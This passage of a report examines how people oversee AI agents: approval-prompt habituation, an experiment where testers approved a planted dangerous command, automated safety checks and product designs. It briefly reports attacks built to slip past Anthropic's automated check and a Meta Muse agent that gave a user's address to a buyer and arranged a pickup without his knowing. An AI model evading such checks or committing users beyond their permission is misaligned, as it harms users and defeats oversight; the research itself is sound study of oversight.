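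The two trends are also averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who turned off the prompts are the ones who interrupt. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate in other ways. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

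Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions therefore depends on how often the agent needs help as well as how carefully people watch it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions from 707 software projects, separates corrections, rejections and reports of failure. These categories are more useful than a raw count because only some interventions stop the agent from doing something the user doesn't want.

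### Single actions and whole plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep approval prompts on approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task.

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate means that many people click without reading. That may be true, but we can't infer it from the rate alone, because a user who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if only 3 in 100 should be refused. Most requests are probably for routine commands, such as listing the files in a folder.

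Comparing this with the figure for plans helps a little, because it shows that people using the same product do sometimes say no. But a plan covers the whole job, which gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject it as a way to ask for changes. People also seem to care more about plans. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Similarly, a tenant might reject a plan that begins with accepting the new rent but not care which folder the agent opens first.

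The percentages are approximate because a language model identified these decisions and classified them by who had made each one. Still, users may approve single commands quickly partly because they are happy with the division of labour.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one that allows any Python program to run, whatever it does. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

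Writing an auto-approval rule is more deliberate than clicking "yes", but people may do it to escape the prompts rather than because they trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. Some people accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt lacked information users needed. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine even if the script is destructive, so a user who reads the whole prompt can approve or reject the command but still has little control over what happens.

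### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether approval prompts protect people from harmful actions. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers and paid them to take part in a coding study, in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

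Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on a program that automatically reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous. The program blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so the check also blocked 143 − 6 = 137 of those. Of the 1,053 commands tested, that leaves 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 that both the check and the testers allowed.

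| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers' overall refusal rate also overstates how useful they were as a backup, because they refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked less alarming to people.

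The rate among ordinary users could well differ from 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have recognised the danger and reasonably decided it didn't matter. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, which would have raised the rate.

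The comparison with the check is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocks safe commands, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. One of Anthropic's customers saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but it's unclear how many of those blocks were mistakes. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and published the experiment to support a change to the product's default settings.

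Its evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. A model graded the harm, and people who chose the check may have differed from people who didn't. Rates in flagged sessions are also a poor estimate of how often such harm occurs in general.

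Despite these reservations, 910 approvals of a clearly dangerous command are strong evidence that a prompt does not ensure a person has considered the action. Even if people refused three times as often when working on their own projects, they would still approve most of the commands.

### Whether attention fades with repetition

Habituation is the decline in people's attention to approval prompts as they see more of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

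Habituation would produce this result, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Someone who approves every prompt immediately gets through more of them in an hour than someone who reads them. Randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

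The reviewers didn't seem to be getting more lenient in general, since approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Shorter changes might have been easier to approve, but the agents' changes didn't get shorter.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that people who had simply learned that the agents were reliable would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely. This isn't very convincing, because reviewers comment when they find faults, so better code would lead to both more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

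The reviewers' approval rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 97%, because they examined finished work and could comment without approving or rejecting it. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, they asked for changes only 5.6% of the time.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Yet 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt those claims of careful reading, although the experiment and the survey involved different groups of people.

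Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly.

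How often there is something to refuse may matter more, because people get used to saying yes when nearly every prompt is harmless. In Yan's experiment, people who had to decide on every action of a simulated agent refused 60% of the actions they hadn't requested. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and 7 were for unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

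Skimming commands before approving them can be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read properly. A user who reads every command properly then spends almost three hours for each dangerous one she catches. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a file she can restore in five minutes. But she has to decide how carefully to read before she knows which kind of command it is.

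### What people bring to a chatbot

Most people who use AI don't run coding agents, so ordinary conversations are useful evidence too. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026, excluding Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. The Stanford group includes researchers who devised the Human Agency Scale.

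A language model rated each task by whether mistakes could be undone, how much harm they could cause and who would see the result. Of the conversations it could rate, 44% involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo, and another 12% involved high-stakes ones. Together these make up about 37% of all conversations (0.56 × 0.66), because 34% contained no task to rate. Anthropic's summary, which puts them at over half of conversations, is true only of the rated ones. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

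In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. In 18%, Claude did the task alone or with little input. People left the work to Claude most often when they wanted a slide presentation (59%) and rarely when they asked for personal medical guidance (5%).

People also became more involved as the stakes rose. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones, and people used Claude's answer unchanged less often (13%, down from 21%). However, they reworked the answer less often for high-stakes tasks (52%) than for consequential ones (60%), and more often asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most, but people might equally want to understand high-stakes work, such as a contract, before they change it.

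These results fit quite well with what people say they want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, respondents asked for assistance more often than for a finished result, and most conversations with Claude seem to go that way. But a chatbot can do little besides assist, because it waits for the person to type, and someone who asks it to draft a contract still has to send the contract herself. The results are therefore evidence that people consult AI about serious matters, but not that they let it act on those matters.

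The 72% also depends on how researchers define the categories. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations from November 2025 as "augmentation", its term for people working with Claude. Shao and colleagues couldn't read the conversations to check the model's labels. They tested their instructions for each measure on 10 public conversations, where the model's labels at first matched human labels only 56% of the time, and revised the instructions until all the labels matched. Because they used those same examples to revise the instructions, the match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for a quarter of a million other conversations.

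The researchers chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome results, but Anthropic ran the analysis and could review the paper for accuracy, privacy and confidential information. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and trusted.

### What people say and what they do

What people say they want conflicts most clearly with what they do when they use agents. Most Americans in Pew's poll wanted more control over AI, and the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to see an email before the agent sent it. Yet Claude Code's users approve nearly everything, and many turn off the approval prompts.

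Differences in the people and actions involved explain part of this conflict. The poll covered the general public, whereas Claude Code's users are mostly people who chose a tool for writing software. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A tenant using an agent to write to her landlord might insist on reading the letter before it is sent, but approve the 40 file searches leading up to it without checking them. Her approval rate would be very high even if she read the letter carefully.

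Users can also want to stay involved without wanting to approve each step. Most of Anthropic's employees reported that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. The company has still made the automated check, rather than approval prompts, the default for its staff. They can set the task, correct the agent and test the result without deciding on every command.

But developers' wishes and habits still conflict somewhat when the same people report both. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, yet 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. The shares for any single kind of action were lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other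 sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Salerno and colleagues warn that such approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what people want. People who want to be asked also don't necessarily use the opportunity well. In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions these people hadn't requested, they approved 67% of them.

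Some of these approvals may have been sincere. A traveller might be glad that the agent offered to buy a lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. But people who had set no rules and decided on every action approved only 40% of the same unrequested actions. Overall, the group with rules blocked unrequested actions about 20 percentage points less often, after adjustment for differences between the actions. Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. People who had already set rules may have felt that they had done their checking, although the experiment can't confirm this.

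Participants reported high control whether they approved every action, set rules or let a model decide which actions to ask about. None of their ratings differed reliably between the group that let the most through and the other groups.

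## How to design agents that act before a person reviews the work

Users want an agent to ask before some actions, especially ones they can't undo. But Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and each additional prompt may make people less attentive. A designer has to decide which actions the agent should ask about and how else to protect users from the others.

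### When asking is worth the interruption

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that software should compare acting, asking and doing nothing, and choose the option with the highest expected value. He applied this to LookOut, a program that read a person's email in Microsoft Outlook, estimated how likely she was to want an appointment, and could open her calendar with the details filled in.

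The values in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| What the program does | If she wants an appointment | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, acting has an expected value of p, asking has 0.8, and doing nothing has 0.2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.8p. Asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 25%, and acting is better than asking once p exceeds 80%. These thresholds depend on the situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window annoys her more, so the threshold for acting should be higher. LookOut let people set the thresholds themselves.

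Horvitz's model has no term for a person who says yes without reading. The simplified rule below, which is only illustrative, adds one. It leaves out doing nothing, because the user has already given the agent a job. The agent should ask when

d × q × L + a > c

- q is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- L is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted action.
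- a is the cost to the user of not having been asked, even if the result is fine.
- c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's emails are unwanted, a bad one costs $100, and each interruption costs $0.50.

| Situation | d | L | a | Value of asking | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user catches every bad email | 1 | $100 | $0 | $2.00 | Yes |
| She catches 13.6% of them | 0.136 | $100 | $0 | $0.27 | No |
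| She catches 13.6% and minds not being asked | 0.136 | $100 | $1 | $1.27 | Yes |
| She catches every one, but can undo most of the damage | 1 | $5 | $0 | $0.10 | No |

With a loss of $100, asking is worthwhile at *a* = 0 only if she catches more than a quarter of the bad emails, but at *a* = $1 it is worthwhile even if she catches none. A prompt can therefore be worth having because it respects her right to decide, even if it gives her almost no protection. That is legitimate as long as neither she nor the designer counts it as a safety measure.

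The rule understates the cost of a prompt if a designer applies it to each action separately, because d falls as the number of prompts rises. Suppose an agent sends 10 emails and makes 90 file searches a week. If it asks only about the emails, the user might catch 60% of the bad ones. Each prompt then gains 0.6 × $2 − $0.50 = $0.70, or $7 a week in total. If the agent also asks about the searches, the user might start to skim and catch only 20% of the bad emails. Each email prompt then loses $0.10, and the prompts about searches, which rarely do harm, cost another $45 a week in interruptions.

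Nobody knows these numbers for a real user, and a is especially hard to estimate, so the rule is more useful for seeing which of them a design feature changes. A good preview raises d, an undo button lowers L, and a well-timed question lowers c.

### Limits by type of action

Pochampally and colleagues propose four features for agents: permissions for each type of action, previews before irreversible or externally visible actions, notices of side effects, and a clear visual difference between advice and action. They sketched an interface that combines all four but haven't tested whether it reduces delegation regret.

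When permissions are set by type of action, a user might tell the agent to always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer. This saves her attention for the actions she cares about. Pochampally and colleagues warn that if there are too many settings, people may choose ones that are far too permissive or too strict just to be done with them.

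Some evidence suggests that people are permissive when they decide in advance what an agent may do. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance also let more unrequested actions through.

The type of an action can also be a poor guide to how much harm it does. A command that discards changes to a file matters much only if the user hasn't saved them elsewhere. Uploading code is routine if it goes to the company's private storage but a leak if it goes to a public site. Anthropic's automated check now considers whether the changes are saved elsewhere and where the code is going before it allows such an action. The tenant could set a similar rule in plain words by letting her agent answer the landlord about repairs but not about money.

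Some people seem to prefer an agent with narrow access to one with broad access that asks for approval before sensitive actions. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports a July poll in which readers of a technology newsletter chose how much access to give an agent on their work computer. Only 3.5% chose broad access with approval for sensitive actions, 23.7% chose access to selected folders and apps with full logs, and 72.8% would let it only make suggestions. The readers volunteered to answer, so the percentages don't represent the public. The narrow-access option also included full logs, so the poll can't show which of the two appealed to people.

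### Plans and previews

Approving a plan lets the user influence the direction of the work before the agent has done much of it, and replaces many separate approvals with one. Claude Code's users take this chance to object, rejecting plans far more often than single actions. But flaws can be hard to notice in a tidy plan, and participants in an experiment by He and colleagues trusted nearly every flawed plan they saw.

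A plan also can't cover what the agent has yet to find out. The tenant might approve a plan to accept any rent up to $1,850, and the landlord might then agree to $1,800 but add a ban on pets. Cheng and colleagues list features that designers of agents should consider, and they separate editing the original plan from taking part when the agent changes it. An agent could reasonably handle most changes alone and return to the user only if the new plan involves contacting someone else, spending more or committing her to something new.

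A preview shows the user the action itself just before it takes effect. An email preview could look like a normal compose window, and a file preview could mark the agent's additions and deletions. A preview should raise d compared with a prompt that says only "Reply to landlord?", because the user can see the rent in the letter. After using OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. This is good evidence that they wanted previews, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have caught. Previews can slow an agent down, and an agent can't preview a step that depends on results it doesn't have yet.

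An agent can commit its user to something before the last step of a task. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who had Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle an online sale. According to screenshots he posted, it agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission it already had. In either case, a preview of the finished arrangement would have come too late to keep his address private. A negotiation may need one check before the agent shares personal information and another before it accepts a deal.

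Users also need to know when an agent has stopped advising and started acting. OpenClaw's interface didn't clearly show when an action would take effect outside the interface. Pochampally and colleagues recommend showing advice as ordinary text, and actions with a preview and a button to confirm. But if the task moves back and forth between advice and action, the user has to keep stopping to confirm.

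### Questions and interruptions

An approval prompt invites a yes or no, whereas an open question can bring out something the agent doesn't know. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contrasts an agent that asks the user to confirm the report format it picked with one that asks what she needs from the report. If the landlord has offered a lease with or without a parking space, the tenant can answer "Do you still need the parking space?" in two seconds. "Send this letter?" takes longer to answer properly, and she may not notice that the letter mentions parking. But an agent can only ask about a choice it recognises, and some participants in the Apple study would rather it guessed than asked.

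How much a question disrupts someone depends partly on when it is asked. Horvitz recorded how long several LookOut users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tool, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to wait until people had probably finished reading before it offered help. If someone ignored its question, it withdrew after a while, and if it couldn't determine which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week. Horvitz generally advised that an uncertain program should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. By that standard, an agent that gets no answer from the tenant should leave its reply in her drafts folder.

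Being able to interrupt an agent gives users control only while they are watching it. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users can pause their dot, one of the company's new personal agents, at any time. But a dot also works between conversations, when its user may not know there is anything to stop.

Stopping an agent partway through a job can leave things worse than letting it finish. If the tenant halts an agent after it cancels her home insurance but before it buys the new policy, she is uninsured. A stop button should come with a summary of what the agent has and hasn't done, and ideally a way to take over or go back. Cheng and colleagues list all of these as controls to consider, but didn't measure how much each one helps.

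### Delayed sending and undo

If most actions are fine, offering undo takes much less of the user's time than asking before every action, because the user only has to step in when something has gone wrong. In the worked example, undo cut the loss from $100 to $5, so it was no longer worth interrupting even a perfect reviewer.

The $5 depends on the user noticing the mistake. If undoing it costs nothing and she notices 95% of mistakes in time, the average loss is 0.05 × $100 = $5. If she notices only half, the average loss is $50. A prompt to a perfect reviewer is then worth 0.02 × $50 = $1.00, so asking is worthwhile again. An undo button is worth little if nobody looks at the changes. Cheng and colleagues treat discovering an agent's error and recovering from it as separate problems.

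Undo also has to restore what matters to the user. An agent can restore a deleted file, but if it moves a dentist appointment, it may not be able to move it back, because the dentist may have given the old time to someone else. When the software can't reverse an action, another company sometimes can. For example, Meta lets Muse pay through Link, a payment service that offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases (Meta, 2026). This reduces the loss from an unwanted pair of shoes, but it won't help with a non-refundable flight.

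Delayed sending lets the user undo an action that would otherwise be irreversible. The agent finishes the email, tells her it will go out in, say, 30 minutes, and sends it unless she cancels. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

If r is the chance that the user cancels a bad email in time, the delay saves r × q × L. With r at 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.02 × $100 = $0.40 per email. The inattentive reviewer's prompt saved $0.27 and cost $0.50 in interruption. The delay holds up the email, and its notice takes some of the user's attention. If she rarely looked at her notices, the delay would be worse than a prompt, because the email goes out unless she cancels it.

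Researchers have little direct evidence about how well delayed sending works for AI agents. They don't know how often people would cancel in time, or whether the chance to cancel would prevent delegation regret. Someone who dislikes an agent that acts without her permission may also dislike one that takes her silence as permission. Until researchers test this, a delay seems better suited to routine messages than to a lease. It is a poor choice for urgent messages and for users likely to be offline longer than the delay.

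### Logs and proof of completion

A log shows the user what the agent has done without asking her to approve it. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a log that shows in real time which files an agent creates, changes or opens beyond what the task needs. Students were surprised that OpenClaw saved a schedule file, and several were concerned that it read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline. A log would have revealed both, and the user could then have deleted the schedule file. But she can't undo an agent's reading of a document, so if she doesn't want the agent to see something, she has to restrict its access beforehand.

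A log doesn't help people review an agent's work if it is too long to read. An agent that lists 40 searches and one deleted folder in the same small type has disclosed the deletion, but a reader could easily miss it. A more useful log would put the deletion first, next to a button that restores the folder, and summarize the searches in a single line.

Proof of completion is narrower and easier to check. For example, a cancellation email from a gym is better evidence than an agent's statement that it cancelled the membership. Proof works well for jobs with a clear end, such as a payment or a booking. It can't show that the agent should have done the job, or that it did nothing else. There is also little evidence that people want proof, and it comes mainly from a few comments in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*.

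### What current products do before asking

Companies differ on what an agent may do before a person reviews its work. The table compares OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude apps, based on the companies' descriptions.

| Product | What it may do without asking | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Whatever the user has allowed it to do on its own | When she sets its rules, and when an action needs her approval |
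| Muse | Browse, fill in forms, negotiate and continue work after she closes the app | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase |
| Claude apps, in automatic mode | Actions that an automated check considers safe | If the check blocks an action and Claude needs her permission to go on |

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots also look for work that nobody has given them. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), they do this background research with read-only tools. This limit is sensible because an agent that invents its own tasks is more likely to do something unwanted. In one example from the announcement, a dot noticed that a man had forgotten to invoice a publication,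 prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it.

Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that a limited number of US subscribers have also been able to let Dots complete purchases since November. The users' rules now matter more, because a badly chosen one can cost money.

Muse's defaults are closest to what the students asked for. Meta says Muse checks with users before it sends an email, and that they can let it read their mail without letting it send any. It also shows them everything it has done and plans to do. A separate agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, and users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives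 told Axios they didn't want Muse to ask about every small action, because people would start approving by reflex.

Anthropic went further and stopped asking users to approve each action by default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams started in automatic mode, unless the user had already chosen another default. Customers on its Enterprise plan had to opt in at first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individuals and teams. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

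The check blocks actions that it classifies as irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to a company drive had failed. But it missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

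An automated check lowers q in the rule. If it stopped 89% of unwanted emails, as one did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the unwanted share of the remaining emails would fall from 2% to about 0.22%. Asking a perfect reviewer about each remaining email would then be worth 0.0022 × $100 = $0.22, which is less than the interruption costs. But a dangerous command is probably much easier to recognise than an email the user wouldn't have sent.

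The check also doesn't address a, because it looks for harm and for actions that don't fit the user's instructions, and the email to the professor was harmless and fit them. The students would probably have objected just as much if a second program had approved it. An automated check may be a good substitute for 40 prompts about commands, but it can't replace a preview of a letter written in the user's name.

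A company can also have its agent keep asking for approval. Mistral, a French AI developer, makes an agent called Work. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* states that Work stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. The rule is easy to understand and would have satisfied the students. But it requires approval for a new calendar entry as well as for an email to a client, so someone who uses Work all day may stop reading its prompts.

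These are the companies' own descriptions of how their products should behave. The man whose buyer turned up unexpectedly was using the product with the most reassuring description.

### Which actions can wait for review

Reviewing an action afterward works well if the user can undo it with little effort or expense, will notice a problem before it spreads, and doesn't mind that the agent acted without asking first. The table applies these conditions to some jobs the tenant might give the agent.

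| Action | Can she reverse it? | A suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Find the old lease in her mailbox | There is nothing to reverse | Act, and log what the agent opened |
| Edit her budget, keeping the earlier version | Yes | Act, then show the changes |
| Add an inspection to her private calendar | Yes | Act, then tell her |
| Cancel a magazine subscription | Usually, by subscribing again | Act, then show the magazine's confirmation |
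| Buy a lamp with free returns | Mostly | Act within a spending limit, then send the receipt |
| Confirm a time with a plumber | Yes, with some awkwardness | Delay sending, with a chance to cancel |
| Give a stranger her address | No | Ask first |
| Permanently delete old tax records | No | Ask first, or move them to the trash instead |
| Accept a new lease | No | Ask first, and show the full letter |

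These arrangements are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no experiment has tested them as a set. People will disagree about individual rows. For example, a tenant who guards her calendar may want the agent to ask before adding the inspection, even though she could delete it in a second.

Designers can often change an action so that people can safely review it afterwards. For example, if an agent moves records to the trash instead of deleting them, a person can restore them for as long as the trash keeps them. Programmers get a similar benefit when an agent proposes changes to a copy of their code. Anthropic reports that at the software company Adobe, an agent builds and checks web pages in automatic mode, and engineers then review the finished changes. The agent doesn't need permission for each step because its changes are still only proposals when the engineers see them.

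The number of actions also matters. One misfiled email is easy to move back, but an agent that misfiles 3,000 overnight creates a day's work for the user unless she can undo them all at once. An agent should therefore ask before processing a very large batch, or process a few items first and show her the result.

Sometimes waiting also does harm. If the landlord's offer expires on Friday while the tenant is on a plane, an agent that waits for her approval may lose her the flat, and one that accepts may commit her to a year's lease she doesn't want. The agent could instead email the landlord to ask for three more days. She can't take that email back either, but it does her almost no harm if she would rather have refused the offer.
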